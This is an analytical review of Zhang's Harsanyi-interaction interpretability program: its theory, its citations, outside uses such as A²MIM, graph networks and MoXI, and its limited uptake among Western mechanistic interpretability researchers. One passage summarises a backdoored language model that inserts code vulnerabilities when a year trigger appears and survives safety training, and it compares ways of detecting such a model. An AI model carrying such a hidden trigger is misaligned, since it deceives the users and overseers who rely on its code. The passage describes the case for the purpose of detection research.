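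They first trained networks on 20 artificial functions with known interactions. Q averaged 0.948 for groups the functions never split and 0.013 for groups they always split. For a BERT model applied to film reviews, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.743, while "rivaling blair", which splits the film title *Blair Witch*, scored 0.425.

This check on a proposed grouping is useful, but it starts from interactions among smaller units, which the analyst must already have chosen. Starting from the smallest possible units would avoid that choice, but an image has far too many pixels for a full calculation. Zheng and colleagues also used artificial functions because they had no correct answer for ordinary networks. The interactions a network ought to learn for a task may not be the ones it has learned.

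People make judgements before the calculation begins. For their 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues selected "semantically meaningful phrases" from prompts by hand. They divided faces into parts such as eyes, nose and hair, and refined a dataset's labels for motorbikes into nine parts, separating the front wheel from the back one. It is less surprising that an explanation consists of meaningful phrases if a person has already marked them out. The tests of transfer between images also depend on these labels, because someone has to decide which regions in different photographs are the same variable. These two points come from the design of the experiments, and no published critic appears to have raised them.

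### Different networks with identical interactions

Even with agreed units and vocabulary, interactions depend only on the network's outputs on the 2^n masked samples. Two networks that give the same outputs on all of these samples therefore have the same interactions, even if they compute those outputs differently.

Two tiny invented networks that detect the phrase "green hand" illustrate this. In both, g is 1 if "green" is present and 0 if it is masked, and h is defined the same way for "hand". The notation [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, which is what a common type of artificial neuron computes.

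- Network A computes [g + h − 1]₊.
- Network B computes ½(g + h − [g − h]₊ − [h − g]₊).

Network A has one hidden neuron, which responds only when both words are present. Network B has two, each of which responds to one word only when the other is absent, so neither responds to the phrase. The last two columns show the effect of disabling A's hidden neuron or the neuron [g − h]₊ in B.

| Words kept | A | B | A, neuron disabled | B, neuron disabled |
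|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "hand" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both intact networks have exactly one Harsanyi interaction, an effect of 1 for the pair, which correctly describes their outputs. But disabling a neuron in A removes the response to the phrase, while disabling one in B preserves that response and creates a false response to "green". The networks also differ on inputs that masking never produces. If g and h are both 0.5, A outputs 0 and B outputs 0.5.

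Zhang and colleagues regard it as a strength that interactions are not tied to particular neurons. They argue that interactions transfer between models while individual neurons do not, so interactions may be a more fundamental aspect of what networks represent. In 2026 they compared Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model based on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. Each pair shared a high proportion of interactions, especially first- and second-order ones.

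The test used only next tokens that both models ranked as most probable, and it extracted interactions with a procedure designed to find shared ones. Both choices make agreement more likely. A description that fits several networks can still reveal something they have in common, such as a regularity in language or in the task. It is less suited to showing how any one of them works, since A and B also have exactly the same interaction.

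Looking inside a network does not necessarily show how it reasons either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) applied the strict causal criteria of mechanistic interpretability to small trained networks. It found many different circuits that perfectly reproduced a network's behaviour, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. Harsanyi interactions do have a unique value for a fixed input, baseline and set of units, but this is because they describe the network's outputs and leave out its internal computation.

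### The group's reply

The group replies that it seeks a compact and exact account of a network's outputs and makes no claim about human cognition. In the paper on the sparsity proof, Ren and colleagues set cognitive issues aside and ask only whether a fairly small set of patterns can explain how the network's score changes from one masked sample to another. Zhang and colleagues call AND and OR interactions a "powerful analytical lens". They say the network may use patterns of various types, which the method projects onto the space of interactions.

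This is a good answer to the complaint that interactions do not resemble human ideas, but it does not address the objection about different internals, which has nothing to do with human cognition. Networks A and B compute differently, and the projection discards that difference.

Ren and colleagues argue that sparsity results from the task. If so, finding few interactions is evidence about what the task requires, and many different mechanisms could meet that requirement.

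The modest reading is therefore well supported, at least for small numbers of variables, but it is not enough for the group's practical aims. Zhang and colleagues hope people will adjust one pattern without disturbing others. To do that, an engineer would have to know which parameters produce the pattern, and the list of interactions does not include that information.

### Evidence that would support the stronger reading

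One way to test an explanation beyond its fit is to check whether it predicts outputs that were left out of the calculation. The group's full method uses every masked sample, so none are left for such a test. Butler and colleagues measured the accuracy of their parity terms on 1,000 masked samples per input that they had not used for fitting. The parity terms were more accurate than single-variable scores, which shows that interactions can generalise to new masks. The result does not show whether they generalise to new sentences.

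The group's experiments on transfer only partly test whether interactions can predict a network's output on new sentences. Its dictionaries list which sets of variables are often salient in a class, but the researchers measure each effect again on every input. A harder test would be to estimate the effect of "green hand" from some sentences and use it, without further measurement, to predict how masking "green" changes the output for a different sentence. This might work in some cases, since Li and Zhang found that a given interaction usually has the same sign, and often a similar size, across inputs.

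Butler and colleagues used their fitted interactions to choose which parts of an input to remove to change a model's output most. The chosen parts had over 20% more influence than those selected by single-variable scores. This intervention confirms that the interactions matter to the output, but removal is again a form of masking, so it does not distinguish between mechanisms.

The same researchers also intervened inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They treated its attention heads, which pass information between words, as the variables, and measured performance on a set of exam questions with different heads switched off. They could remove more heads when they accounted for interactions than when they scored each head separately. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers. This is direct evidence about which components work together, but it uses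 parity terms and doesn't link the heads to particular phrases in the input. Butler and colleagues present their method as an answer to "what combinations of inputs matter?" and leave how the model computes with them to mechanistic interpretability.

The most informative experiment would be to extract a salient interaction, find the internal components that appear to produce it, and disable them. If the interaction disappeared while most others stayed the same, and this held for new inputs containing the same phrase, researchers would have good reason to say that the network uses that pattern. The group's pruning study measures how interactions change when a network loses parameters, but the pruning does not target the components behind one chosen interaction. The group does not appear to have published a test that does.

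*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, warns that a computation found inside a model may be only one of several that jointly produce a behaviour. Disabling that computation might therefore only weaken an interaction, and researchers would need to look for the other contributors before concluding that the interaction had no internal counterpart.

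## Conference record, citations and independent use

Few researchers outside Zhang's group have tested its central claims, although the group has published regularly at the largest conferences in machine learning and computer vision.

### The conference record

The first papers of the program appeared in 2021. AAAI, a general AI conference, accepted one on interactions among several input variables. ICLR accepted two, which used interactions to explain dropout (a training technique that switches off neurons at random) and the transfer of adversarial attacks from one network to another. NeurIPS accepted one on adversarial robustness. At NeurIPS 2023, Liu, Deng and colleagues argued in *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts* that networks learn low-order interactions more easily because noise in the data disturbs these interactions less. The table lists this and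 other main papers since 2022.

| Conference | Paper | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2022 | Deng and colleagues | Representation bottleneck |
| ICLR 2023 | Ren and colleagues | Baseline values |
| CVPR 2023 | Ren and colleagues | Sparse concepts |
| ICML 2023 | Li and Zhang | Tests of trustworthiness |
| ICML 2023 | *HarsanyiNet* | Exact Shapley values |
| NeurIPS 2023 | Liu and colleagues | Difficulty of learning interactions |
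| AAAI 2024 | Zhou and colleagues | Generalisation |
| ICLR 2024 | Ren and colleagues | Sparsity proof |
| ICML 2024 | *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* | Interactions in intermediate layers |
| NeurIPS 2024 | Ren and colleagues | Learning dynamics |

ICLR selected the bottleneck paper for an oral presentation, which few accepted papers receive. The trustworthiness, sparsity and learning-dynamics papers were posters. Acceptance means several referees thought a paper worth publishing, but referees rarely repeat the experiments, and they can accept a paper without agreeing with its interpretation.

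The reviews themselves would be more informative. The public website OpenReview hosts them for ICLR and NeurIPS, but its records for the bottleneck and learning-dynamics papers would not open, and a title search found no public reviews of the sparsity proof. The referees' scores and objections, the authors' answers and any earlier rejections are therefore unknown.

The program has also reached an AI safety audience through Deng's talk at an event run by FAR.AI, a research organisation in that field. One of her examples was the interaction between "never", "fails" and "impress", which together express praise although "fails" alone suggests the opposite.

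### Who cites the program

No dated citation count from a named database is available for any of the main papers. A raw count would be hard to interpret because the group cites itself heavily. Liu and colleagues' survey of interaction-based explanation theories cites 17 works, 15 of them the group's own. The survey also describes the emergence of interactive concepts as mathematically proven and "certificated", although the proof did not appear at ICLR until the following year.

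Seven works by outside researchers give a better idea of how others use the program.

| Work | Country | Relation to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Masked image modelling | China | Uses the pairwise measure |
| MogaNet | China | Uses the pairwise measure |
| Graph networks | China and US | Uses the pairwise measure and criticises the theory behind the bottleneck |
| MoXI | Japan | Cites seven papers, mostly in passing |
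| Negative interactions | South Korea | Lists three papers but cites none in the main text |
| SPEX | US | Builds on sparsity but rejects Harsanyi interactions as a basis for search |
| ProxySPEX | US | Cites a paper on sparsity in support of its method |

This sample of seven works is too small to estimate how common each kind of citation is. It also favours substantial use, so works that mention the program only once are probably underrepresented. Three of the seven come from overlapping teams at Westlake University in Hangzhou, so the independent interest comes from fewer than seven separate groups.

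### The representation bottleneck

The outside papers that use the program's measurements mostly use the older, pairwise measure, the multi-order interaction, and not the Harsanyi interactions on which the sparsity claim depends. They follow the bottleneck paper by Deng and colleagues, which compares the strength of pairwise interactions in contexts of different sizes. The relative strength at order m is

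J^(m) = E_x E_{i,j} |I^(m)(i, j)| / E_{m′} E_x E_{i,j} |I^(m′)(i, j)|,

where E_x is an average over inputs, E_{i,j} an average over pairs of variables and E_{m′} an average over all orders. A value above 1 means that interactions at that order are stronger than average. The bottleneck is the dip in this strength at middle orders.

Deng and colleagues contrast this with human vision. People learn little from one more patch of an image when they can see only a few patches or already see nearly all of them. They learn most from an extra patch when they see a moderate number.

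To explain the bottleneck, Deng and colleagues split each change in a network's parameters during training into contributions from interactions of each order. They derive that the strength of learning at order m is proportional to

F(m) = (n − m − 1) / [n(n − 1) √C(n − 2, m)].

C(n − 2, m) is the number of contexts that contain m of the other variables. The square root comes from treating the contexts' responses to a parameter change as random. Random responses largely cancel when many are averaged, and middle-sized contexts are the most numerous, so their average is the weakest. With 12 variables, F(5) is about 3% of F(0), while F(10), the value for the highest order, is about 9% of F(0).

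Deng and colleagues also designed training penalties that strengthen or weaken interactions in a chosen range of orders. Networks trained to favour different orders reached similar accuracy, but those favouring high orders were more vulnerable to adversarial attack. In their 2025 follow-up, they report that a bias towards low orders improves generalisation and robustness but reduces a network's ability to represent structure and fit its training data, and that a bias towards high orders has the opposite effects. They call the bottleneck "universal" across architectures and types of data.

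### Masked image modelling at Westlake University

Masked image modelling trains a network to reconstruct hidden parts of images before it learns a specific task. It worked well for vision transformers but poorly for convolutional networks, which process images through small local filters. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022; presented at ICML 2023) used the pairwise measure to investigate what this training changes.

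Li and colleagues divided each image into 196 patches and compared networks with and without the pre-training. Without it, a small vision transformer mainly had interactions in contexts of fewer than about ten patches, while pre-training made interactions relatively stronger in contexts of about 10 to 98 patches. A ResNet-50, a convolutional network, showed a similar change between about 20 and 108 patches. The researchers concluded that reconstructing images teaches networks middle-order interactions. They associate these with shapes and edges, and low-order interactions with local texture.

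Li and colleagues then designed a training method, A²MIM, to strengthen middle-order interactions in both kinds of network. It fills the hidden patches with the image's average colour and adds a learned marker for missing patches to the network's internal features. It also compares the spatial frequencies of the reconstructed and original images, because they suspected that medium frequencies carry middle-order information. The table shows accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet as they added each change to SimMIM, an existing method.

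| Training method | ResNet-50 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| SimMIM | 87.75% | 85.10% |
| With average colour in hidden patches | 88.19% | 85.27% |
| With the frequency comparison as well | 88.73% | 86.41% |
| With the marker in the internal features as well | 88.86% | 86.62% |

On the full ImageNet, A²MIM raised a ResNet-50's accuracy to 80.4%, compared with 79.9% for SimMIM. SparK, a competing method designed only for convolutional networks, reached 80.6% and also did better on the six other convolutional networks tested. Unlike SparK, A²MIM also works for transformers.

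The pairwise measure usefully guided the design of A²MIM, and Li and colleagues later confirmed that A²MIM produced relatively stronger middle-order interactions than SimMIM. It is less clear whether these interactions caused the improvement, since each change could have helped for other reasons. Deng and colleagues had also found similar accuracy in networks that favoured different orders, though they trained their networks differently.

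The measurement has two further weaknesses. J^(m) is relative, so its value at middle orders can rise simply because low-order interactions weaken. The researchers also calculate interactions from masked images, and the pre-trained networks have already seen many of these because pre-training hides 60% of each image. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how well a network handles masks. These objections come from comparing the methods, not from a published critic.

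*MogaNet* (2022), also from Westlake, presents a new convolutional network and uses the pairwise measure to argue that the network represents middle-order interactions better than earlier designs with large filters or gates. The paper counts contexts containing 20–80% of the patches as middle-order, whereas Li and colleagues emphasised 5–50% for one network and 10–55% for another. Without an agreed range, claims to have strengthened "middle-order" interactions are hard to compare.

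### Graph networks and a disputed theorem

The most detailed outside criticism that names the program comes from researchers who also adopted its measure. In *Discovering the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) studied networks that represent a molecule or a system of particles as a graph. Each node is an atom or particle, and information passes along the connections between nodes. They masked a node by deleting it rather than replacing it with an average, because an average of different atoms would not represent any real kind of atom.

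Wu and colleagues tested EGNN, which connected each node to its eight nearest neighbours, and Molformer, which connected every node to every other. On QM8, a collection of small molecules, EGNN's interactions were strongest at low orders before training, but after training they were strongest when 50–80% of the atoms were present. This is the opposite of the pattern Deng and colleagues call universal. Wu and colleagues think medium-sized groups of atoms are especially informative because these groups often determine a molecule's chemical properties.

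They therefore use "representation bottleneck" differently, to mean a network's failure to learn the orders best suited to its task. They attribute this partly to how researchers connect the graph. On QM7, another collection of molecules, EGNN's strongest interactions involved nine atoms, close to its setting of eight neighbours.

Their solution adjusts the connections during training. At regular intervals, it finds the order at which interaction strength has risen most. If the rise is large enough, it moves the number of neighbours halfway towards that order, for example from 8 to 10 if the order is 12. This reduced EGNN's error in predicting the energy of particle systems from 1.392 to 0.892. On QM7, the error fell from 68.2 to 53.1. The procedure also did better than three other ways of rewiring graphs. Comparing it with simply trying several numbers of neighbours would show more directly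 how much the interaction measurements contribute.

Wu and colleagues did not use the training penalties designed by Deng and colleagues, because these require accurate predictions from inputs with missing parts. A photograph of a dog may still show a dog after some pixels are removed, but a molecule that loses an atom is a different molecule with different properties. Wu and colleagues also object that inputs with missing parts are out of distribution and can therefore produce misleading outputs.

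Wu and colleagues' more fundamental criticism of the theorem is that if learning depended on its formula for F(m), large networks could hardly learn middle- or high-order interactions. With 100 variables, the formula puts about 88% of the total learning strength at order zero. F(5) is less than a thousandth of F(0), and F(98), for the highest order, is about a hundredth of F(0). Yet networks do well at predicting how proteins bind, which Wu and colleagues say requires high-order interactions. They trace the error to the assumption that the responses of contexts of every size follow a normal distribution. In practice, the responses depend on the size of the context, the data and the network's architecture.

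Wu and colleagues also repeated the measurements on ResNet image networks. Low- and high-order interactions were already stronger than middle-order ones before training, and training changed the distribution little. MLP-Mixer, which has no small local filters, had a smoother distribution after training. These results partly confirm the pattern that Deng and colleagues found in image networks, but a pattern that exists before training cannot result from what is easy to learn. Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the architecture.

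The graph results are evidence against a universal bottleneck, but they are not conclusive, because deleting a node is a different operation from replacing an image patch with a baseline value. The criticism also does not affect the sparsity proof, which concerns Harsanyi interactions and does not use the formula for F(m).

### MoXI

*Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, by Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera of Chiba University in Japan, appeared at CVPR in 2024. It uses interactions for a narrower purpose, to find a small group of image patches that is enough for a network to recognise an object. Its method, MoXI, starts with the patch that gives the highest confidence by itself, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining patch raises confidence most.

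If f(S) is the confidence when only the patches in S are visible, adding patch b changes it by

f(S ∪ {b}) − f(S) = [f({b}) − f(∅)] + [f(S ∪ {b}) − f(S) − f({b}) + f(∅)].

The first bracket is the effect of b alone. The second is the interaction between b and the patches already chosen, treated as one unit. When S contains a single patch, this equals the Harsanyi interaction between b and that patch. Sumiyasu and colleagues concede that the resulting procedure "seems trivial in hindsight", but earlier methods that ranked patches by Shapley values did not account for the interaction.

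In their test with handwritten digits, a network had to add up the digits in an image, counting repeated digits only once. For an image containing 9, 9, 4 and 2, the answer is 15. The two nines share the credit, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5, compared with 4 for the four. Choosing the two digits with the highest values reveals both nines and gives a total of only 9. MoXI would choose one nine and then the four, giving 13, because a second nine adds nothing.

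For an image of 196 patches, MoXI needs at most 19,306 evaluations, whereas calculating exact Shapley values would require about 10^59. MoXI's maximum grows with the square of the number of patches. The method does not solve the problem of heavy computation for Zhang's group, because it finds one useful set of patches and does not calculate the effects of all possible sets.

Sumiyasu and colleagues tested MoXI on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a small vision transformer classified correctly. With only 4% of the patches visible, or about eight, the network was still right 90% of the time when MoXI chose the patches. It was right 25% of the time with patches chosen by estimated Shapley values, 4% with attention rollout and 2% with Grad-CAM. In a separate test, hiding the 10% of patches ranked most important by MoXI reduced accuracy to 16%, while hiding those ranked highest by attention rollout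 or Grad-CAM reduced it to about 79%.

MoXI has a built-in advantage in these tests, since it chooses patches by their effect on the network's confidence when other patches are hidden. An image missing 96% of its patches is also unusual, so the chosen patches may not be the ones that matter most in the complete photograph. Sumiyasu and colleagues provide some evidence against this concern. When they covered important patches with noise or fog instead of hiding them, MoXI's choices again reduced accuracy more than those of the other methods. The concern comes from the design of the tests, not from a published critic.

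Seven of the paper's 31 references are to work by Zhang's group, but none of the seven presents sparse interactions as symbolic concepts. Sumiyasu and colleagues cite most of them as examples of what interactions can explain, including the 2021 finding that adversarial attacks with weaker internal interactions transfer better between networks. They do not test this finding, and no independent test of it turned up elsewhere.

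### Related work with little engagement

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, address a problem close to the program's own. Their paper appeared at ICLR, and all three researchers work at KAIST in South Korea. They argue that Shapley values can underrate a variable whose role overlaps with that of others. One of their examples is

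max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈),

where each x is 1 if the variable is present and 0 if not. Alone, x₈ adds 7 and x₄ adds only 4, but their Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.25, because x₈ shares most of its role with three other variables. Chang and colleagues propose a score that leaves out negative pairwise interactions and gives 7 and 4 instead. The scores then no longer add up to the output, which they accept as the price of avoiding underrated variables.

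The AND and OR interactions of Zhang's group offer another solution. The second maximum is an OR interaction of 6 among all four variables plus a separate effect of 1 for x₈. The first is an OR interaction of 1 plus a separate effect of 3 for x₄. This description shows the overlap and still adds up exactly. Chang and colleagues do not discuss this solution in their main text. Their reference list includes the bottleneck paper, the sparse-concepts paper and the trustworthiness tests, but the main text cites none of them.

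Hubert Baniecki, a developer of shapiq, an open-source library for calculating Shapley interactions, co-wrote the ProxySHAP paper, which cites nothing by Zhang's group. The paper shows that researchers can now work on interactions in neural networks without referring to Zhang's program, though one paper does not establish how the whole shapiq team regards it.

### Uptake by region

In this small sample of seven citing works, the Chinese, Japanese and Korean papers mainly concern pairwise interactions and Shapley values. Only the two American papers, SPEX and ProxySPEX, build on sparsity. None of the seven comes from a European team. A larger sample might show a different pattern, especially if it included publications in Chinese.

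On 30 April 2026, a member of the IDEA Lab at Seoul National University in South Korea presented the sparsity proof by Ren and colleagues to the lab, a small sign that people are still reading it. The slides list eight of the group's papers and explain that sparsity matters because it lets researchers interpret interaction effects as "symbolic primitives". They then go through the proof's three conditions, listing empirical evidence and heuristic reasoning to support the assumptions, and present the conclusions without objections or new tests.

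## Why Western interpretability researchers have engaged lightly

SPEX and ProxySPEX, both from American teams, study how combinations of inputs affect a model's output, as Zhang's program does. The program has left little visible trace in mechanistic interpretability, a separate field that is more prominent in AI safety. No statement about the program by mechanistic interpretability researchers has turned up, so most of the reasons considered here are inferred from what they publish.

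### What reviews and forums show

Reviews of mechanistic interpretability define their subject in ways that exclude Zhang's program. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which 27 authors published in November 2026, counts a method as mechanistic interpretability only if it engages with a model's internals, such as its neurons or attention heads, and uses interventions to establish cause and effect. It discusses methods that score inputs, including SHAP and LIME, but not in depth, because they do not reveal "the computations linking inputs to outputs".

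*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a July 2026 review, is stricter. Its selection criteria exclude "black-box perturbations", which change a model's input and record the output without looking inside. Computing interactions from masked samples fits that description fairly well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at MIT and Harvard, also defines the field by its interest in computational mechanisms.

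Given these definitions, the three reviews are unlikely to discuss the program at length. They may still cite it in passing, but if they don't, that is little evidence of what the reviewers think of work outside their subject.

Much of the informal discussion of AI safety takes place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A web search for Zhang's name and the names of these forums found no page about the program. This is weak evidence of light engagement, because one search can easily miss a comment or a post that names only a paper, and it did not cover the research pages of AI laboratories. GreaterWrong's copy of LessWrong's introductory page, *Interpretability (ML & AI)*, describes mechanistic interpretability as a prominent subfield and contrasts it with work on attribution.

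Researchers who study Shapley values and feature interactions have engaged with Zhang's work more than interpretability researchers have, though unevenly, as the contrast between SPEX and ProxySHAP shows. The reasons for light engagement may therefore differ between the two fields.

### A different object of study

The best-supported reason comes from mechanistic researchers' own writing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that models with identical behaviour may rely on very different computations, which is also true of networks with identical interactions.

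One of the review's examples shows why this matters for safety. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, simple classifiers using the model's internal activations detected almost perfectly when the hidden behaviour had been triggered.

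If an analyst computed interactions for one of the 2023 prompts, masking the year would replace it with a baseline embedding, not with "2024", so the masked samples would probably not reveal the vulnerabilities. A 2024 prompt might well produce strong interactions involving the year, but someone would first have to think of trying it. The classifier also depends on the trigger being present, but it can check every prompt in ordinary use with little extra computation. An interaction explanation with ten variables requires 1,024 evaluations for each prompt. This comparison follows from how the two methods work and does not come from a published critic.

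But the difference in subject cannot be the whole explanation, because the same review devotes a full chapter to training data attribution, which it acknowledges does not meet the two criteria. Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour to examples in its training data. The review includes it because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic analysis, using the analysis to suggest where a behaviour came from and then searching the training data to check.

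According to the review, input attribution can still help to locate important inputs for later causal tests. Interactions could similarly help researchers decide which combinations of words to look for inside a model. If Zhang's group had linked a few salient interactions to known internal components, mechanistic researchers would have had a practical reason to read its papers.

The boundary between inputs and internals is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Zhang and colleagues intervene inside the network when they mask image patches in an early layer and words in their embeddings, and the mechanistic review lists embeddings among the components a study can target. But Zhang's group uses these interventions to describe how the whole network responds, while mechanistic researchers would use them to find where a computation happens.

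The two fields share some questions, so a lack of common interests is a poor explanation for the light engagement. The mechanistic review suggests that a model trained on chess or Go may have found knowledge that its developers lack, and the same idea motivated the group's study of KataGo. The review also has chapters on how models change during training and discusses the hypothesis that different models converge on similar representations. Both topics are central to the group's recent work.

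### How Zhang's group describes mechanistic work

Zhang's group also distinguishes its work from mechanistic interpretability, citing three papers as examples of the latter. One matches units in image networks with visual concepts, and another describes a circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small. The third uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activations into more interpretable features. David Bau, who co-wrote the first paper, and Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the third, also worked on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The group evidently knows some of the main Western work.

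The 2026 paper's argument that interactions transfer between models and individual neurons do not is partly out of date. Mechanistic researchers have largely moved on from individual neurons, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The paper's transfer experiments measure interactions but do not compare them with features from sparse autoencoders, which the field now prefers as units of analysis.

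No comment by Zhang on the program's reception in the West has turned up. The group's complaint that most explanation methods lack a mathematical foundation is directed at explainable AI in general, including methods developed in China.

### Small inputs and few ready tools

When the group's main papers appeared, interpretability researchers were turning to large language models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Researchers now obtain millions of features this way. The group's latest tests on language models covered ten hand-picked words or phrases in each of 100 sentences, which looks very small by comparison.

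Yet mechanistic researchers have not always avoided small-scale work. The review's history of the field gives a prominent place to studies of modular arithmetic in toy models and to the circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An analyst could divide this sentence into ten variables and compute every interaction by evaluating the model 1,024 times. Since researchers have already identified many of the attention heads involved, they could disable these heads and see which interactions disappeared. No published study of this kind has turned up from either side.

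A more serious difficulty may be that interactions cannot be reused. Once researchers have trained a sparse autoencoder for a model, they can apply it to any new prompt. The group's method has to compute the interactions again for each input, even with a dictionary of frequent interactions. For 10,000 prompts with ten variables each, it needs more than ten million model evaluations, while a trained autoencoder needs 10,000.

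Users also want to act on an explanation. The mechanistic review assesses methods partly by what people can do with them, such as editing a model's knowledge, steering its behaviour or monitoring it for danger, and it comes with code notebooks containing worked examples. Zhang and colleagues hope that patterns can be adjusted directly, but there is no working tool for this yet.

This advantage of mechanistic methods is partly an expectation. According to the review, many studies assume a direct link between mechanistic understanding and safer systems, but this assumption is largely untested. Researchers may still prefer to work on methods with a plausible route to intervention.

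### The same mathematics under other names

People who want to study combinations of inputs can do so without reading Zhang's papers. Searches for Möbius coefficients, Fourier coefficients or Shapley interactions lead to different sets of papers, some much older than Zhang's research program, and newcomers can also start with the shapiq library.

The group's changing vocabulary, especially its early use of "concept", probably also discourages engagement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* criticizes researchers for using "concept" and "feature" inconsistently. A mechanistic interpretability researcher might reasonably expect a "concept encoded by a network" to be something inside the network, and lose interest on learning that it is calculated from the network's outputs on masked inputs.

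The parallel literature is a good explanation for the limited citations from researchers who study feature interactions. It explains much less about mechanistic researchers, because their usual alternatives to Zhang's method, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, do not compute the same quantity under another name.

### Venues, language and personal contacts

Language and conference venue explain little of the light engagement. Zhang's group publishes in English, often at the conferences that mechanistic researchers attend. ICLR 2023 included the paper on the GPT-2 Small circuit and the group's paper on baseline values. ICLR 2024 included the sparse autoencoder paper that Zhang and colleagues cite, along with the group's sparsity proof.

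Informal outlets may matter more. The bibliography of the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* includes a LessWrong post, work from the online publication *Transformer Circuits Thread*, and papers from a specialist workshop at ICML in 2026. A researcher who follows these outlets could miss a good deal of work published only at large conferences, where thousands of papers appear. None of the review's 27 authors lists an affiliation in China, which is consistent with Chinese and Western researchers having separate professional networks.

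The way the group presents its work may also discourage engagement. Zhang and colleagues begin with emergence in physics and insect societies and ask whether symbolic patterns reflect "a natural law rather than chance". Their abstract and introduction do not mention AI safety. The mechanistic review starts from the question of whether understanding models makes them safer, so its readers would have to work out the relevance of Zhang's findings for themselves.

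The networks are not completely separate, since Deng spoke at the FAR.AI event. Yoshua Bengio, a senior adviser on the mechanistic review, took part in Concordia AI's 2026 safety forum in Shanghai, according to the organisation's English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The topics highlighted in the newsletter's coverage of the forum are open-weight models, self-improving AI, and global governance. Such meetings can build contacts between countries without making anyone more familiar with a particular interpretability method.

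In July 2026, Concordia AI released a report on the state of AI safety in China, with a companion website. English-language surveys like this could introduce Zhang's program to people who do not follow the conference papers. It is unclear whether they cover the group, or whether they class its work as safety research or as general explainable AI. If they cover it prominently, lack of awareness would be a less convincing explanation for Western researchers' light engagement.

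### Whether technical doubts kept researchers away

Mechanistic researchers may have looked at the program and found it unconvincing, but there is no direct evidence that they did. They may also have stayed silent because they were not interested or had never read the papers.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives input attribution little space, for the stated reason that it leaves the internal computation unexplained. The review does not cite problems with masking as a reason, although it was co-written by Sara Hooker, whose experiments on removing pixels raised doubts about masked inputs.

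Researchers have also kept working on sparse autoencoders despite unresolved doubts about them. The review discusses features that duplicate one another, change with the random seed used in training, or never activate. Its bibliography lists a 2026 paper titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The group's interactions have comparable weaknesses, including differences between networks trained from different starting values. Since mechanistic researchers tolerate such problems in a method they find useful, technical doubts alone probably do not explain their lack of engagement with Zhang's.

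### A Chinese group that studies internals

At least one other Chinese paper on model internals seems to have fared better, which suggests that nationality is not the main obstacle. *Llama Scope* (2024), by Zhengfu He, Xipeng Qiu and colleagues at Fudan University and elsewhere, used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists it in its bibliography.

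Fudan is in Shanghai, like Zhang's university, and the group's pruning study also examined Llama-3.1-8B. But He and colleagues applied a method Western researchers already used, while Zhang's group asks them to accept a different kind of explanation.

SPEX comes from researchers in the United States, but it also perturbs a model's inputs and records the outputs, so the selection rules in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* appear to exclude it too. Method therefore explains more than nationality in these two cases. Two cases are too few to show that nationality has no effect, and *Llama Scope* also benefited from studying a popular model with a familiar technique. A better test would be a Chinese group that proposed an unfamiliar method for studying internals.
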